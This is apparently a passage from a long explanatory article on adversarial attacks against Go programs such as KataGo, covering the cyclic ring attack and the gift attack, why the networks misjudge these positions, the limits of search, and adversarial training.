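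Sanyan Caijing posted this to a Chinese news site's platform for user uploads, and the article includes no game record, so it is weak evidence about any particular program. Ke's description closely matches the cyclic attack, including the nine stones, so it is probably an account of that attack rather than a new discovery. It is slightly misleading because, judging by the researchers' hand-written attacks, random or confused moves don't beat KataGo. The moves look senseless because they follow a plan that no good player would try against another.

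Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the bug. That is plausible, since every related program Wu examined has the same blind spot, but nobody has shown that it is true.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

A month before Ke's remarks, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a very different way. He received a two-stone handicap in each game and won a three-game match in Seoul by two games to one. The *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, values the handicap at about 17 points.

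The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. It ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to the same newspaper's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

Shin lost the first game on 17 July. KataGo's unusual third move upset Shin's preparation. The handicap gave Shin an early lead, but KataGo steadily reduced it, and a small slip at move 90 turned the game in KataGo's favour. Shin then had to try to kill a white group in the centre, failed, and resigned.

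Two days later, Shin opened with the "flying dagger", a long and complicated corner sequence. Go programs used to misplay it, but Wang's team notes that developers had since fixed the problem. Shin instead used it to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, and said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one stage.

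Shin won the last game by 11.5 points, after announcing a plan to avoid fights and hold safe territory. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which relays South Korean reports, describes a game without a major battle and says Shin turned an attack at move 80 into a large territory. Observers had expected Shin to win one game at most, because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals.

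Shin's plan took account of the opponent, but what it respected was KataGo's strength in fighting. No ring of stones or other trick played a part. The scores even suggest that KataGo outplayed Shin in the games it lost. If the two stones were worth 17 points, KataGo made up about 12 of them in the second game and 5 in the third. (This is only a rough guide, since a program that is behind may take risks that cost it points.)

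Pelrine had beaten KataGo by 2023, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) calls Shin the first human to do so. Shin needed two extra stones and much more thinking time to win two games out of three, which shows that the best human alive is still somewhat weaker than KataGo, though by less than many people had assumed. Pelrine could give KataGo nine stones and win, although Shin would surely beat him in an ordinary game. Pelrine's wins show that KataGo can be exploited, which no amount of ordinary play against professionals would have revealed.

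The comparison is not exact, because Shin faced a newer KataGo. Its developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, but Shin never tried to build a ring, so the match doesn't show whether that training worked.

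## Why does the network misjudge these Go positions?

A beginner can often see that the ring in a cyclic attack is in danger, but KataGo usually detects the danger too late. The most detailed explanation comes from Wu, who thinks the network learned a way of counting liberties that works on almost every shape except a large ring. Other researchers have since tested whether the type of network causes the error.

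### Counting liberties from neighbour to neighbour

Counting liberties lets a player judge a fight without playing it out. When two groups are trying to capture each other, each side fills the other's liberties one move at a time, so the group with more liberties usually wins. A network that counts liberties correctly gets much of the benefit of looking ahead, but a wrong count can lead it to judge a losing fight as won.

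Until 2026, KataGo relied on convolutional networks. Each layer updates every point on the board using the values at that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore crosses the board one step at a time, over dozens of layers, and training has to adjust each layer separately. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line.

Wu suggests that the network would easily learn a simple method in which some channels carry a running count of liberties along connected stones in each direction. For example, if a count of 3 reaches a stone from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own to the north, the count that continues to the west is 4. In a group that branches like a tree, no path leads back to its starting point, so this method counts every liberty once.

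In a ring, the count can come back to where it started and pick up the same liberties again. Here is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement of KataGo. Take 12 stones in a row, with one liberty next to stone 1 and another next to stone 7. Let l_i be the number of liberties next to stone i, and m_i(t) the count at stone i after t layers. All counts start at zero. In one direction, the rule is

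m_i(t + 1) = m_{i−1}(t) + l_i

In an open chain, nothing arrives at stone 1. In a ring, the count at stone 12 feeds back into stone 1.

| Layers | Count at stone 12, open chain | Count at stone 12, ring |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 2 | 4 |
| 36 | 2 | 6 |

Both groups have two liberties, but after the count has gone around the ring three times, the ring seems to have six. To avoid this, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which parts of the ring it had already covered, which would use more capacity and be harder to learn. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so learning to do this would hardly improve average performance. The network handles small rings correctly, such as the stones around a single empty point, because they are very common and a few layers are enough to recognize the whole shape.

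The real network receives more information than the one in the example. According to Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo, the input marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties, so a miscount would have to involve a ring with more than three. But KataGo often detects the danger only one move before the capture, when the input must already show that the ring has very few liberties left. Miscounting is therefore probably not the only problem. The network may also overestimate the ring's chances of connecting to safety or winning the fight in some other way.

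### What happens when the ring is cut

Wu tested the idea by editing positions that the network misjudged. The edits cut the ring, so that the surrounding stones no longer linked back to themselves, but the group inside still couldn't escape. The network then judged the positions correctly. This held whether the liberties were mostly outside the ring or shared with the group inside.

When Wu described this in an online discussion, another participant objected that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems with liberties inside a group, so the counting theory couldn't fully explain the errors. Wu replied that this supports the theory, since KataGo handles those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one. The edited positions support this reply, although Wu doesn't say how many there were. They show that the ring matters, but they can't show that the network counts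 liberties the way Wu describes. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right, even if some details are wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo also misjudges a ring with one stone missing. This is consistent with Wu's test, because a gap is different from a cut. If a player can always close a gap in time, the stones on either side are effectively connected, and a strong network has to treat them that way. An attacker that Tseng and colleagues later trained built rings with such links, including "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. If the opponent plays one of these points, the owner can connect the pairs by playing the other.

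KataGo also misjudges the liberties of groups that are not rings. Before it settled on rings during training, Wang and colleagues' attacker beat KataGo playing without search by luring it into building one huge group, usually not a ring, with few liberties. The stones surrounding this group were ones KataGo could have captured. Instead, KataGo often lost the group by filling one of its last two liberties to connect two parts of it. This attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, whereas the error with large rings often remains even when KataGo searches.

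Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on two positions that differ by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. The researchers then ran the ring position through a later KataGo network that had trained on such positions. Its activations differed from the original network's in much the same channels and in a similar way, so training on rings had an effect on the activations similar to that of breaking the ring.

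These channels are a good place to look for the cause of the misjudgment, but the comparison doesn't show that they produce it. Researchers could test that by patching the channels, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's activations. Nobody has worked out how KataGo counts liberties. Haoxing Du, who studied ladders in Leela Zero, said in the same discussion as Wu that one group had looked into a related problem but hadn't got very far.

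### A rule of thumb about eyes

In a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu is less definite about the cause and gives a different example of a rule that fails on rings. "Eyes" are the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. An eye is false if the stones around it aren't properly connected, because the enemy can then capture some of them and destroy the eye. The rule of thumb is that an eye is false if the enemy controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it.

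The rule can fail when a group forms a loop, because stones that look separated at the eye may be connected around the rest of the loop. Such a group can live with two eyes that both look false, a shape known as a two-headed dragon. Wu says this also confuses people at first, but they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. Neural networks seem to need many more examples.

The rule about eyes is a sensible heuristic that can fail on a loop, but it explains the cyclic attack poorly. A network that relied on it would evaluate some living rings as dead, whereas in the attack KataGo evaluates a doomed ring as safe. Counting liberties twice would make a ring look safer than it is, which matches KataGo's error.

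### Is convolution to blame?

If the problem came from passing information between neighbours, a network that combined information from more of the board at once might avoid it. KataGo's network already does this to some extent. Wu told Go Magic that one of the first improvements was to let it combine information from the whole board within a single layer, which AlphaZero's network could not do. This made KataGo much stronger, but Wu found that it misjudged rings as badly as programs closer to AlphaZero's design. A summary of the whole board can show who is ahead without showing which stones are connected.

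A transformer is a better test because its attention heads can move information directly between distant parts of the board. In 2023, Wu said that a transformer might do better or worse on rings, and that nobody Wu knew had tried one in Go. Tseng and colleagues then built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type designed for images.

Tseng and colleagues divided the board into patches of two by two points, so a 19-by-19 board with a little padding became 100 patches. Their program had the same inputs and kinds of output as KataGo, but used 16 transformer layers instead of convolutional ones. Others had trained transformers on games by people or by convolutional programs, which might have passed on those players' blind spots. Tseng and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, only on games it played against itself. Training took 563 GPU-days, a few percent of the computation used to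 train the KataGo network that Wang's team had attacked.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same thinking time, but with enough search it became very strong. The research team's web page *Vision transformer* gives it an estimated rating of 3877 with 32,768 visits, similar to those of the best professionals. With 65,536 visits, it played three games against professionals, beating Yilun Yang by 12 points, losing to Ryan Li, and then beating Li by 4 points.

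The transformer was still vulnerable to rings. With 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games to the original cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo. After Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of its games even when the transformer had 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring.

The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. A ring on such a board is fairly short, so the distance that information has to travel can't be the main difficulty.

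Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution does not cause the weakness, though they allow that a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid it. The experiment shows that a network can have the weakness without convolutional layers. However, convolution could still make rings harder to learn, and this transformer had far less training than KataGo. The result is also weak evidence of how little computation would be enough to attack a transformer. The new attacker took 4.67 times as much computation to train as the transformer, most of it before the attacker first played against it. The training after that point took about 410 GPU-days, roughly 73% as much as the transformer's own training.

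Part of Wu's explanation could still be correct despite this result. Attention lets a network compare any two patches at once, but the network must still work out which stones belong to the same group. It might follow links from patch to patch over several layers, in which case it could count the same liberties twice, as a convolutional network might. No one has looked inside the transformer to check whether this happens. The 78% loss rate is strong evidence only against the idea that the short reach of each convolutional layer is the whole problem.

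### A network with both kinds of layer

The type of network does seem to make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) compared ResTNet, a hybrid of seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks, with a network of ten convolutional blocks. ResTNet's blocks are ordered so that it alternates between processing local shapes and comparing distant parts of the board. Both networks learned from the same million games between strong human players.

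To test the attack, Ju and colleagues took 24 games from Wang's team in which the cyclic attacker had played KataGo. They chose a position from each game that already contained a ring, and had each network play the attacker 30 times from each position, for 720 games per network. They also tested whether each network could tell who would end up owning the ring and whether a stone could escape from a ladder.

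| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the cyclic attacker | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Average squared error in judging rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Games won against four KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The improvement on rings is large, but the hybrid still judges them poorly. Ownership runs from −1 for White to +1 for Black, so a network that predicted 0 for every point would have an average squared error of about 1, and the hybrid's error was no lower. The convolutional network did much worse because it was often confidently wrong.

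For the ladder test, the researchers froze both networks and trained a small probe on each to predict whether the stone would escape. The final test used 166,500 ladders, half of them escapes and half captures. An uncertain answer counted as wrong, so 59.15% may understate the information in the convolutional network. Ladders can run across most of the board, so the improvement on them supports the view that attention helps with long-range patterns.

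The attacker never trained against the hybrid, so this was a much easier test than the one the vision transformer failed. Before its extra training, the attacker also did badly against that transformer. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the attacker had to build its own rings against the transformer, while Ju and colleagues put them on the board in advance in the hybrid's test. We don't know how many games the hybrid would lose to an attacker trained to beat it.

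Adding attention doesn't always help. On a 9-by-9 board, Ju and colleagues found that a network made only of transformer blocks won 39.85% of its games against KataGo networks, compared with 54.6% for a purely convolutional network and 60.8% for the best mixture of the two. Go seems to require both accurate local reading and a view of the whole board.

### Why self-play doesn't correct the mistake

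With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely candidate. A program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that works against that copy but fails on rings.

Self-play could reinforce the mistake. Suppose the network rates a doomed ring as safe. The search will then assign little value to attacking or protecting it. If the game ends with the ring still on the board, its owner may well win, and the result will train the value network to rate the ring as safe. An outside attacker breaks this pattern because it gains from attacking the ring.

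Skill at ordinary Go may also have made KataGo more vulnerable. Wang's team noticed that a very early KataGo network often survived the attacker's large-group trap because it played unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the group. They compare this to human beginners, who defend too much because they can't tell when they need to. A stronger program stops making these moves and loses the accidental protection.

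The "flying dagger" opening is another sign that training data matter. KataGo's developers fixed its mistakes in this opening by training it on positions they had set up by hand. The vision transformer's training included no such positions, and *Vision transformer* reports that it got into trouble in a flying dagger in its first game against Ryan Li. It won the rematch, in which Li had agreed to avoid the opening. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that different types of network can develop similar weaknesses when they learn from similar games.

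Still, self-play can't be the only way to get this weakness, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned entirely from human games and also misjudged rings badly. It was much weaker than KataGo, which might explain some of its losses from these positions, but doesn't as easily explain its large error on the rings themselves. Large rings in danger are rare in both human games and self-play. Wu says a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and usually makes the Go news.

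The shortage of examples is the best-supported part of Wu's explanation. Within two months after KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, the network's predictions for many such positions had changed dramatically, so it evidently could learn about rings when it saw enough of them.

Even if such rings were so rare that only one game in 2,000 contained one, the 56.6 million games on which KataGo had trained would have included about 28,000 examples, far more than the handful from which a person can learn the danger.

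According to Wu, this difference arises because the network doesn't learn one general idea of a ring. Wu told Go Magic that even ordinary capturing races vary in how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, how large the eyes are, and whether a ko is involved. Sometimes three or four groups fight at once. Self-play covers many combinations in ordinary fights, but what the network learns there doesn't carry over well to rings. A network may therefore judge most rings correctly and still fail on certain combinations.

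Researchers have also debated whether the errors come from the network's design or its training, and the two could combine. One participant in the discussion with Wu imagined a network that can't recognize rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it learns to guard against them there. When the attacker moves to another corner, the network learns to guard that one and forgets the first, and the cycle repeats endlessly. The forgetting may not happen in practice. When Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained a program against new attackers, it kept beating the old ones. But it still lost to new kinds of ring, which fits the idea that the network learns particular cases rather than the general rule.

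### A rule that almost never matters

Tseng and colleagues found another attack on KataGo, which doesn't rely on rings at all. In this "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. If KataGo plays White, the blunder goes like this:

1. White adds a stone next to a single white stone, which leaves the pair with only one liberty.
2. Black fills that liberty and captures both stones.
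3. White needs to capture the black stone that has just been played, but doing so would restore the board to how it looked before step 1.

Positional superko, the strict version of the superko rule, forbids this recapture, so a black group that had seemed dead survives and White loses the game. Under the milder version, situational superko, a board position may repeat if the other player is to move. White was to move before step 1 and Black would be to move after step 3, so White could recapture.

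Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange because KataGo had trained with superko rules and its input marks moves that superko forbids. The gift also would not have helped White even if the recapture had been legal. The input may be of limited use, though, because it marks only moves that are illegal in the current position. When White makes the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away.

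Wu's best guess is that the network generalized too far from harmless cases. The same shape comes up fairly often in real games, but usually after moves in a different order, so no repetition occurs. The version of superko makes no difference in well over 99.9% of positions. Wu found that the network's predictions for the gift positions did not vary with the version of the rule, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the version there.

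Older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the problem did not begin with the version that Tseng's team attacked. The error affects both the policy and value networks, but it involves only two or three moves, so search can correct it more easily than errors in positions with many rings. A network that looked three moves ahead and applied the rules correctly would avoid the gift. Nobody has tested whether KataGo's network fails to represent those moves or represents them but fails to apply the rule.

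The gift attack also helps us judge explanations of the cyclic attack. It takes place in a small area, so limits on how far information can travel in a convolutional network don't explain it. As with rings, the network seems to have learned something that is right in nearly all of its training positions but wrong in a rare case that an attacker can create.

### KataGo's own transformers

On 29 July 2026, KataGo released its first official version that supports transformers, along with transformer networks stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. It began switching self-play to transformers on 25 August. In September, the developers said that training problems were probably still limiting the new networks' strength.

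There seems to be no published test of how these networks judge rings. *Transformers are here* (2026), an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, mentions fewer misreadings of complicated fights but gives no figures and doesn't discuss rings.

Stronger networks may still have the weakness, since KataGo was already superhuman when Wang's team attacked it. Even if the new networks judge rings well, attention may not be the reason, because KataGo's training also includes ring positions. A fair comparison would train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same games, with the same number of rings, and then train a new attacker against each.

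## Does more search make up for the network's errors?

Even if the network misjudges rings, search might find the coming capture in time to prevent most of the harm. When a walk through the search tree reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the score instead of the network, so a program with unlimited search would never make a mistake. Search also corrects Leela's mistakes in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles.

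A little search is enough to stop some attacks on Go programs. Wang and colleagues found that the pass attack won only 15% of its games when KataGo had 8 visits per move, and that it stopped working at 32. One of their hand-written attacks, which plays random moves near the edge of the board, won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but did badly once KataGo had 4 visits. A search only two moves deep can detect the pass attack, because the attacker wins under the rules if KataGo passes and the attacker then passes too.

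The cyclic attack survives far more search. Part of the reason lies in how MCTS decides which moves to explore.

### How the search picks a move to explore

For both players' moves, ordinary MCTS uses much the same formula as the cyclic attacker uses for its own. At each position on its walk, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a)).

As before, Q(a) is the move's average value so far, P(a) its policy probability and n(a) its number of visits. N is the number of visits to the current position, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus that is larger for a move the policy favours and shrinks as the search visits that move.

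A move the search hasn't tried has no average value, so it needs a provisional one. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, a guide by Leela's developers, AlphaZero uses 0, the value of a draw. Leela starts from the value of the current position and subtracts an amount that grows with the total policy probability of the moves already tried. KataGo does something similar.

Suppose KataGo's ring is in danger and only one move saves it. The network rates the ring as safe and gives a move elsewhere a value of 0.9 and a probability of 0.9. The saving move has a provisional value of 0.7 and a probability of 0.001, and c is 1.5. (These numbers are invented.) Until the search tries the saving move, nearly all visits go to the move elsewhere. After N visits, that move's score is about 0.9 + 1.35/√N, and the saving move's score is 0.7 + 0.0015√N.

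| Visits so far | Favoured move | Saving move |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.034 | 0.715 |
| 1,000 | 0.943 | 0.747 |
| 10,000 | 0.914 | 0.850 |
| 20,000 | 0.910 | 0.912 |

The two scores cross after roughly 19,500 visits, so a search that stops earlier never tries the saving move. With AlphaZero's provisional value of 0, the search would first try it after about 362,000 visits.

Trying the saving move once isn't enough for KataGo to choose it. The network had already evaluated the ring as safe, so it probably gives the position after the saving move no higher a value than before. If both moves have a value of 0.9, the formula divides the visits in proportion to the policy's probabilities, and the saving move gets one visit for every 900 the favoured move gets. KataGo will keep playing the favoured move until the search finds that it loses.

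The delay multiplies when the defence requires several unlikely moves. Suppose defending the ring takes two, with an obvious reply in between. With the same numbers, about 19,500 visits have to pass through the first unlikely move before the search tries the second. About one visit in 900 goes through that first move, so the search takes about 17.6 million visits in total. A third such move would raise the total to nearly 16 billion.

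The search has similar trouble detecting that the favoured move loses. It has to follow the attacker's moves around the ring, and the policy may also give those moves a low probability. Whenever a walk stops before the capture, the value network scores the position as if the ring were safe. Once a walk reaches the capture, the stones are gone and the network can score the board correctly. The search then sends more visits down that line, but the low scores still have to outweigh thousands of high ones in the average. This would explain why KataGo often remains confident until just before the capture.

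KataGo's real settings differ from the example. Its sample settings file, *gtp example*, sets the exploration constant to 1.0 plus a logarithmic term. The search also explores more where values fluctuate, shares results between lines that reach the same position, and gives less weight to evaluations that the network marks as uncertain. These features change how many visits the search makes before it tries a neglected move. Weighting by uncertainty probably helps little with rings, because the network is usually confident when it misjudges them.

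### From one visit to ten million

Wang and colleagues measured how often the cyclic attacker beat KataGo without the passing rule as they varied KataGo's search. The attacker always used 600 visits. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each win rate.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
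| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

The small number of games at the highest levels limits what these figures can show. The fall between 4,096 visits and one million is too large to be chance, but the fall between one million and ten million could be. Even so, the whole interval for ten million visits lies above 50%, so there is good evidence that the attacker wins more often than it loses. (Elsewhere in their paper, the researchers give 76.7% for this setting.)

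To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers ran the search on 10 parallel threads at one million visits and 1,024 threads at ten million. With a fixed number of visits, more threads usually mean weaker play, because each thread has to choose its next walk without the results of walks still running on the others. A single thread might therefore have done better with ten million visits.

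Searching ten million visits per move is too slow to be a practical defence, since each move takes more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. The shortest of the eight games at this level on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lasted 306 moves. If KataGo took an hour for each of its 153 turns, it would need more than six days. ELF OpenGo won all its games against top professionals using 80,000 visits per move, 125 times fewer than ten million.

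Search may also protect KataGo less than the win rates suggest. The attacker predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo had no search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. At one million visits, the attacker lost nine of the 50 games, but Pelrine found that in five of them it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. Wang and colleagues then let the attacker simulate some of KataGo's search. The attacker found the right move in all five positions, though it needed between 10 and 100,000 visits of simulated search, depending on the position. If it had won those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%.

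### Giving KataGo another chance

More search could also make KataGo lose less often because it forms fewer rings, even if it judges them no better. Wang and colleagues compare this to a person who rarely eats poisonous mushrooms because they dislike all mushrooms. To test KataGo's judgment directly, they took ten games that KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the attacker. A Go expert on the team found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won, and the team gave KataGo more search at that position.

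| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The zero in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the positions. An inconclusive move, such as a threat that the opponent must answer, only postpones the decision. Ten positions is a small sample, but search clearly improves KataGo's choices in them.

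This earlier attacker had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits, whereas the final version had trained against up to 131,072. The researchers counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself in 25 of the earlier attacker's wins and 25 of the final attacker's wins against KataGo with ten million visits. The average was 6.4 moves for the earlier attacker and 8.4 for the final one. An attacker that trains against more search therefore seems to learn traps that take more moves to complete.

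Even a short trap can take a lot of search to avoid. In six of the earlier attacker's wins, only three moves separated the deciding mistake from the capture. KataGo found the right move in five of these positions with 500,000 visits or fewer. In the sixth, it still chose the wrong move with one million visits and needed 2.5 million to find the right one. Three moves is a short way to look ahead, so the search probably spent too few visits on the important moves because the policy gave them very low probabilities, as in the worked example.

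The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost with one million visits, and it chose a losing move every time. Some of the network's errors therefore persist under any amount of search that is practical today. The five positions don't show how often a billion visits fails, though, because they come only from games that KataGo lost.

### When longer search makes the choice worse

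More visits don't guarantee steady improvement. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested the program on Go endgames that a separate solver can solve exactly. The hardest set had 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, all of which White can win by half a point. A strong KataGo network chose a correct move in 58.2% of them without search and in 73.6% with 100 visits. As they kept doubling the visits, up to 102,400, the success rate rose further and then began to fall.

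In one problem, KataGo chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but later switched to a losing one. It gave the losing moves high chances of winning throughout, so its choice of the winning move was partly luck. In another problem, KataGo never chose the only winning move, and almost all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing one.

With 22 problems, one changed answer moves the success rate by 4.5 points, so the decline may be partly noise. The endgames are also decided by half a point, whereas losing a ring can lower the score by more than 100. But the individual cases are clear, and there is similar evidence from other games. Husna and Müller mention that Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, found chess endgames in which Leela's network had the right move and a small search replaced it with a wrong one. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*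 (2022) reports the same paradox in a range of artificial games.

### Trap states in chess

Researchers found well before AlphaZero that MCTS can overlook short forced losses. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) investigates why MCTS worked well in Go but poorly in chess. It compares UCT, an early form of MCTS without a neural network, with minimax search, which examines every line to a fixed depth and assumes that each side plays its best move.

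Their answer was trap states. A player falls into a level-k trap by making a move that lets the opponent force a win within k moves, counting both sides' moves. Such traps are common in chess, even in strong play. About 12% of 200 grandmaster games had a trap of level 5 or below within reach after 47 moves.

Minimax finds a level-k trap by searching k + 1 moves deep. The researchers gave UCT the same amount of search and recorded its values for the trap move and for the move it rated best. The trap move should have a value close to −1, which means a certain loss.

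| Level of trap | UCT's best move | Trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT barely distinguished a lost position from a good one. Each row comes from a single position, but Ramanujan and colleagues got a similar result in a further test. They started UCT inside the trap, so that every visit had to examine it, and let it search ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT recognized the level-3 trap. At level 5 its estimated value stayed above −0.15, and at level 7 it found the forced win in some runs but not others. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70% of its search effort on positions deeper than the forced win, following lines that looked promising.

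UCT's values become correct with unlimited search, but averaging delays this. If 99 replies to a move are harmless and one wins by force for the opponent, the move loses, but its average value doesn't reflect this until the search concentrates on the winning reply. Minimax search scores the move as a loss as soon as it finds the forced win.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps unlikely in Go, because a game decided by territory rarely ends abruptly along one line of play and dozens of moves later along another. Go games do rarely end that abruptly, but the cyclic attack shows that they can be lost almost as suddenly. The attack better fits the group's later idea of a soft trap, which leads to a large loss in the evaluation instead of immediate defeat. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), they looked for positions in which searches of two and eight moves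 disagreed strongly about the best move's value, and found at least one in 26 of 50 grandmaster games.

These results don't carry over directly to modern programs. A good policy network can send visits to a forced win immediately, which UCT could not do. One simple repair is to add a solver, which records proven wins and losses exactly instead of averaging them. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that MCTS with a solver handled shallow traps well in Breakthrough, a simple board game. But a solver has nothing to record until the search reaches the end of the game. In Go, the loss of a ring usually decides the game long before it ends, so a solver would probably not help in time.

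### Would an exhaustive engine do better?

Stockfish, the best-known descendant of minimax programs, uses alpha-beta search, which skips lines that can't affect the result. It passes the value of the best line back to the root instead of an average. It also cuts short or drops lines that look unpromising, so its search isn't fully exhaustive. Since version 12, a small neural network has evaluated the positions at the end of its lines, so Stockfish also depends on learned evaluation.

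Stockfish differs from Leela mainly in how it spreads its search. Its network takes little compute to run, so it can examine many more positions and rely less on an initial guess about which moves matter. This helped with Plaskett's Puzzle, a chess problem with a long and surprising solution. *Chess AI* (2021) found that Stockfish did better on it because Leela searched deeply along the wrong lines. The comparison covers only one puzzle, and Leela's networks have improved since.

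Endgames with few pieces allow a larger comparison because tables of perfect play exist for them. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) first had both engines choose moves without search. Stockfish chose a move that gave up the win in 1.47% of winning positions, and Leela did so in 1.32%. In four types of endgame where the engines differed most clearly, a search of up to 400 positions greatly reduced the mistakes of both. Leela still made fewer than Stockfish, so exhaustive search isn't always the better safeguard against errors, and much depends on how good the evaluation is.

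Exhaustive search is also poorly suited to Go. With 200 legal moves per turn, there are 8 million sequences of three moves and about 2.6 × 10^18 of eight. In the final attacker's wins, the capture came an average of eight moves after the mistake. Even in the best case, alpha-beta would have to examine a few billion positions to search that far. If it stopped one move before the capture, it would rely on the same kind of learned evaluation as MCTS, so the network's errors about rings would affect its results too.

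### Information from outside the network

Search provides an independent check on the network when it reaches facts that come from the rules: which moves are legal, which stones are captured, and who has won. The pass attack fails against a small search because the rules determine the winner within two moves. In the cyclic attack, the decisive fact is the capture, and until the search reaches it, the result mostly reflects the network's own evaluations. Search can fail even when the decisive fact is close. The gift attack takes only two or three moves, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it beat a later KataGo, trained on ring positions, in 91% of games at 512 visits.

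The value network can also correct the policy's errors, and in Leela's forgotten puzzles it usually does once the search has tried the right move. With rings, however, the value network makes the same mistake as the policy. The two share most of their layers and learned from the same games, so they are likely to share some blind spots.

For the same reason, a second program is useful only to the extent that its errors differ from the first's. Sadmine and colleagues found that Stockfish and Leela tend to go wrong in different endgames, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes. Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would be a poor check on KataGo's judgment of rings, since both misjudge them too. Husna and Müller's solver shares none of these weaknesses because it works out the result from the rules, but it can only handle endgames that divide into small, separate areas.

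## Does adversarial training remove the weakness?

Search can't make up for a network that misjudges rings, so the obvious repair is adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data to teach the network to withstand them. KataGo's developers have added ring positions to its self-play since December 2022. Tseng and colleagues went further, alternately training an attacker and a defender against each other. Both defended networks stopped the attacks they had trained on but lost to newly trained attackers.

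### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers start a small share of self-play games from hand-made positions in which the cyclic attack is already under way. KataGo then plays both sides and learns from the game as usual. This can help even if the network still misjudges some rings of stones, because once it gives the saving move a reasonable probability, search can explore that move and find that it works.

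Tseng and colleagues report that 0.08% of games started this way at first. Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring, which the developers also added, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. After two months, Wu wrote in the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that predictions were still improving from one network to the next, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

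An estimated 14,000 to 50,000 of KataGo's training games started from a ring between the start of the defence and December 2023. Training produced about 870 million new positions in that period, which is about 17 million games at roughly 50 positions per game.

The original attacker soon stopped working. It had won every game against the undefended KataGo when KataGo played without search. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page by Wang's team, KataGo's May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the attacker, also without search. By December 2023, the attacker no longer won any games.

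### A new attacker for each new network

Wang and colleagues then let the original attacker continue training, this time against the May 2023 network. After about 1,150 more GPU-days, the attacker won 47% of 400 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games when KataGo had 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

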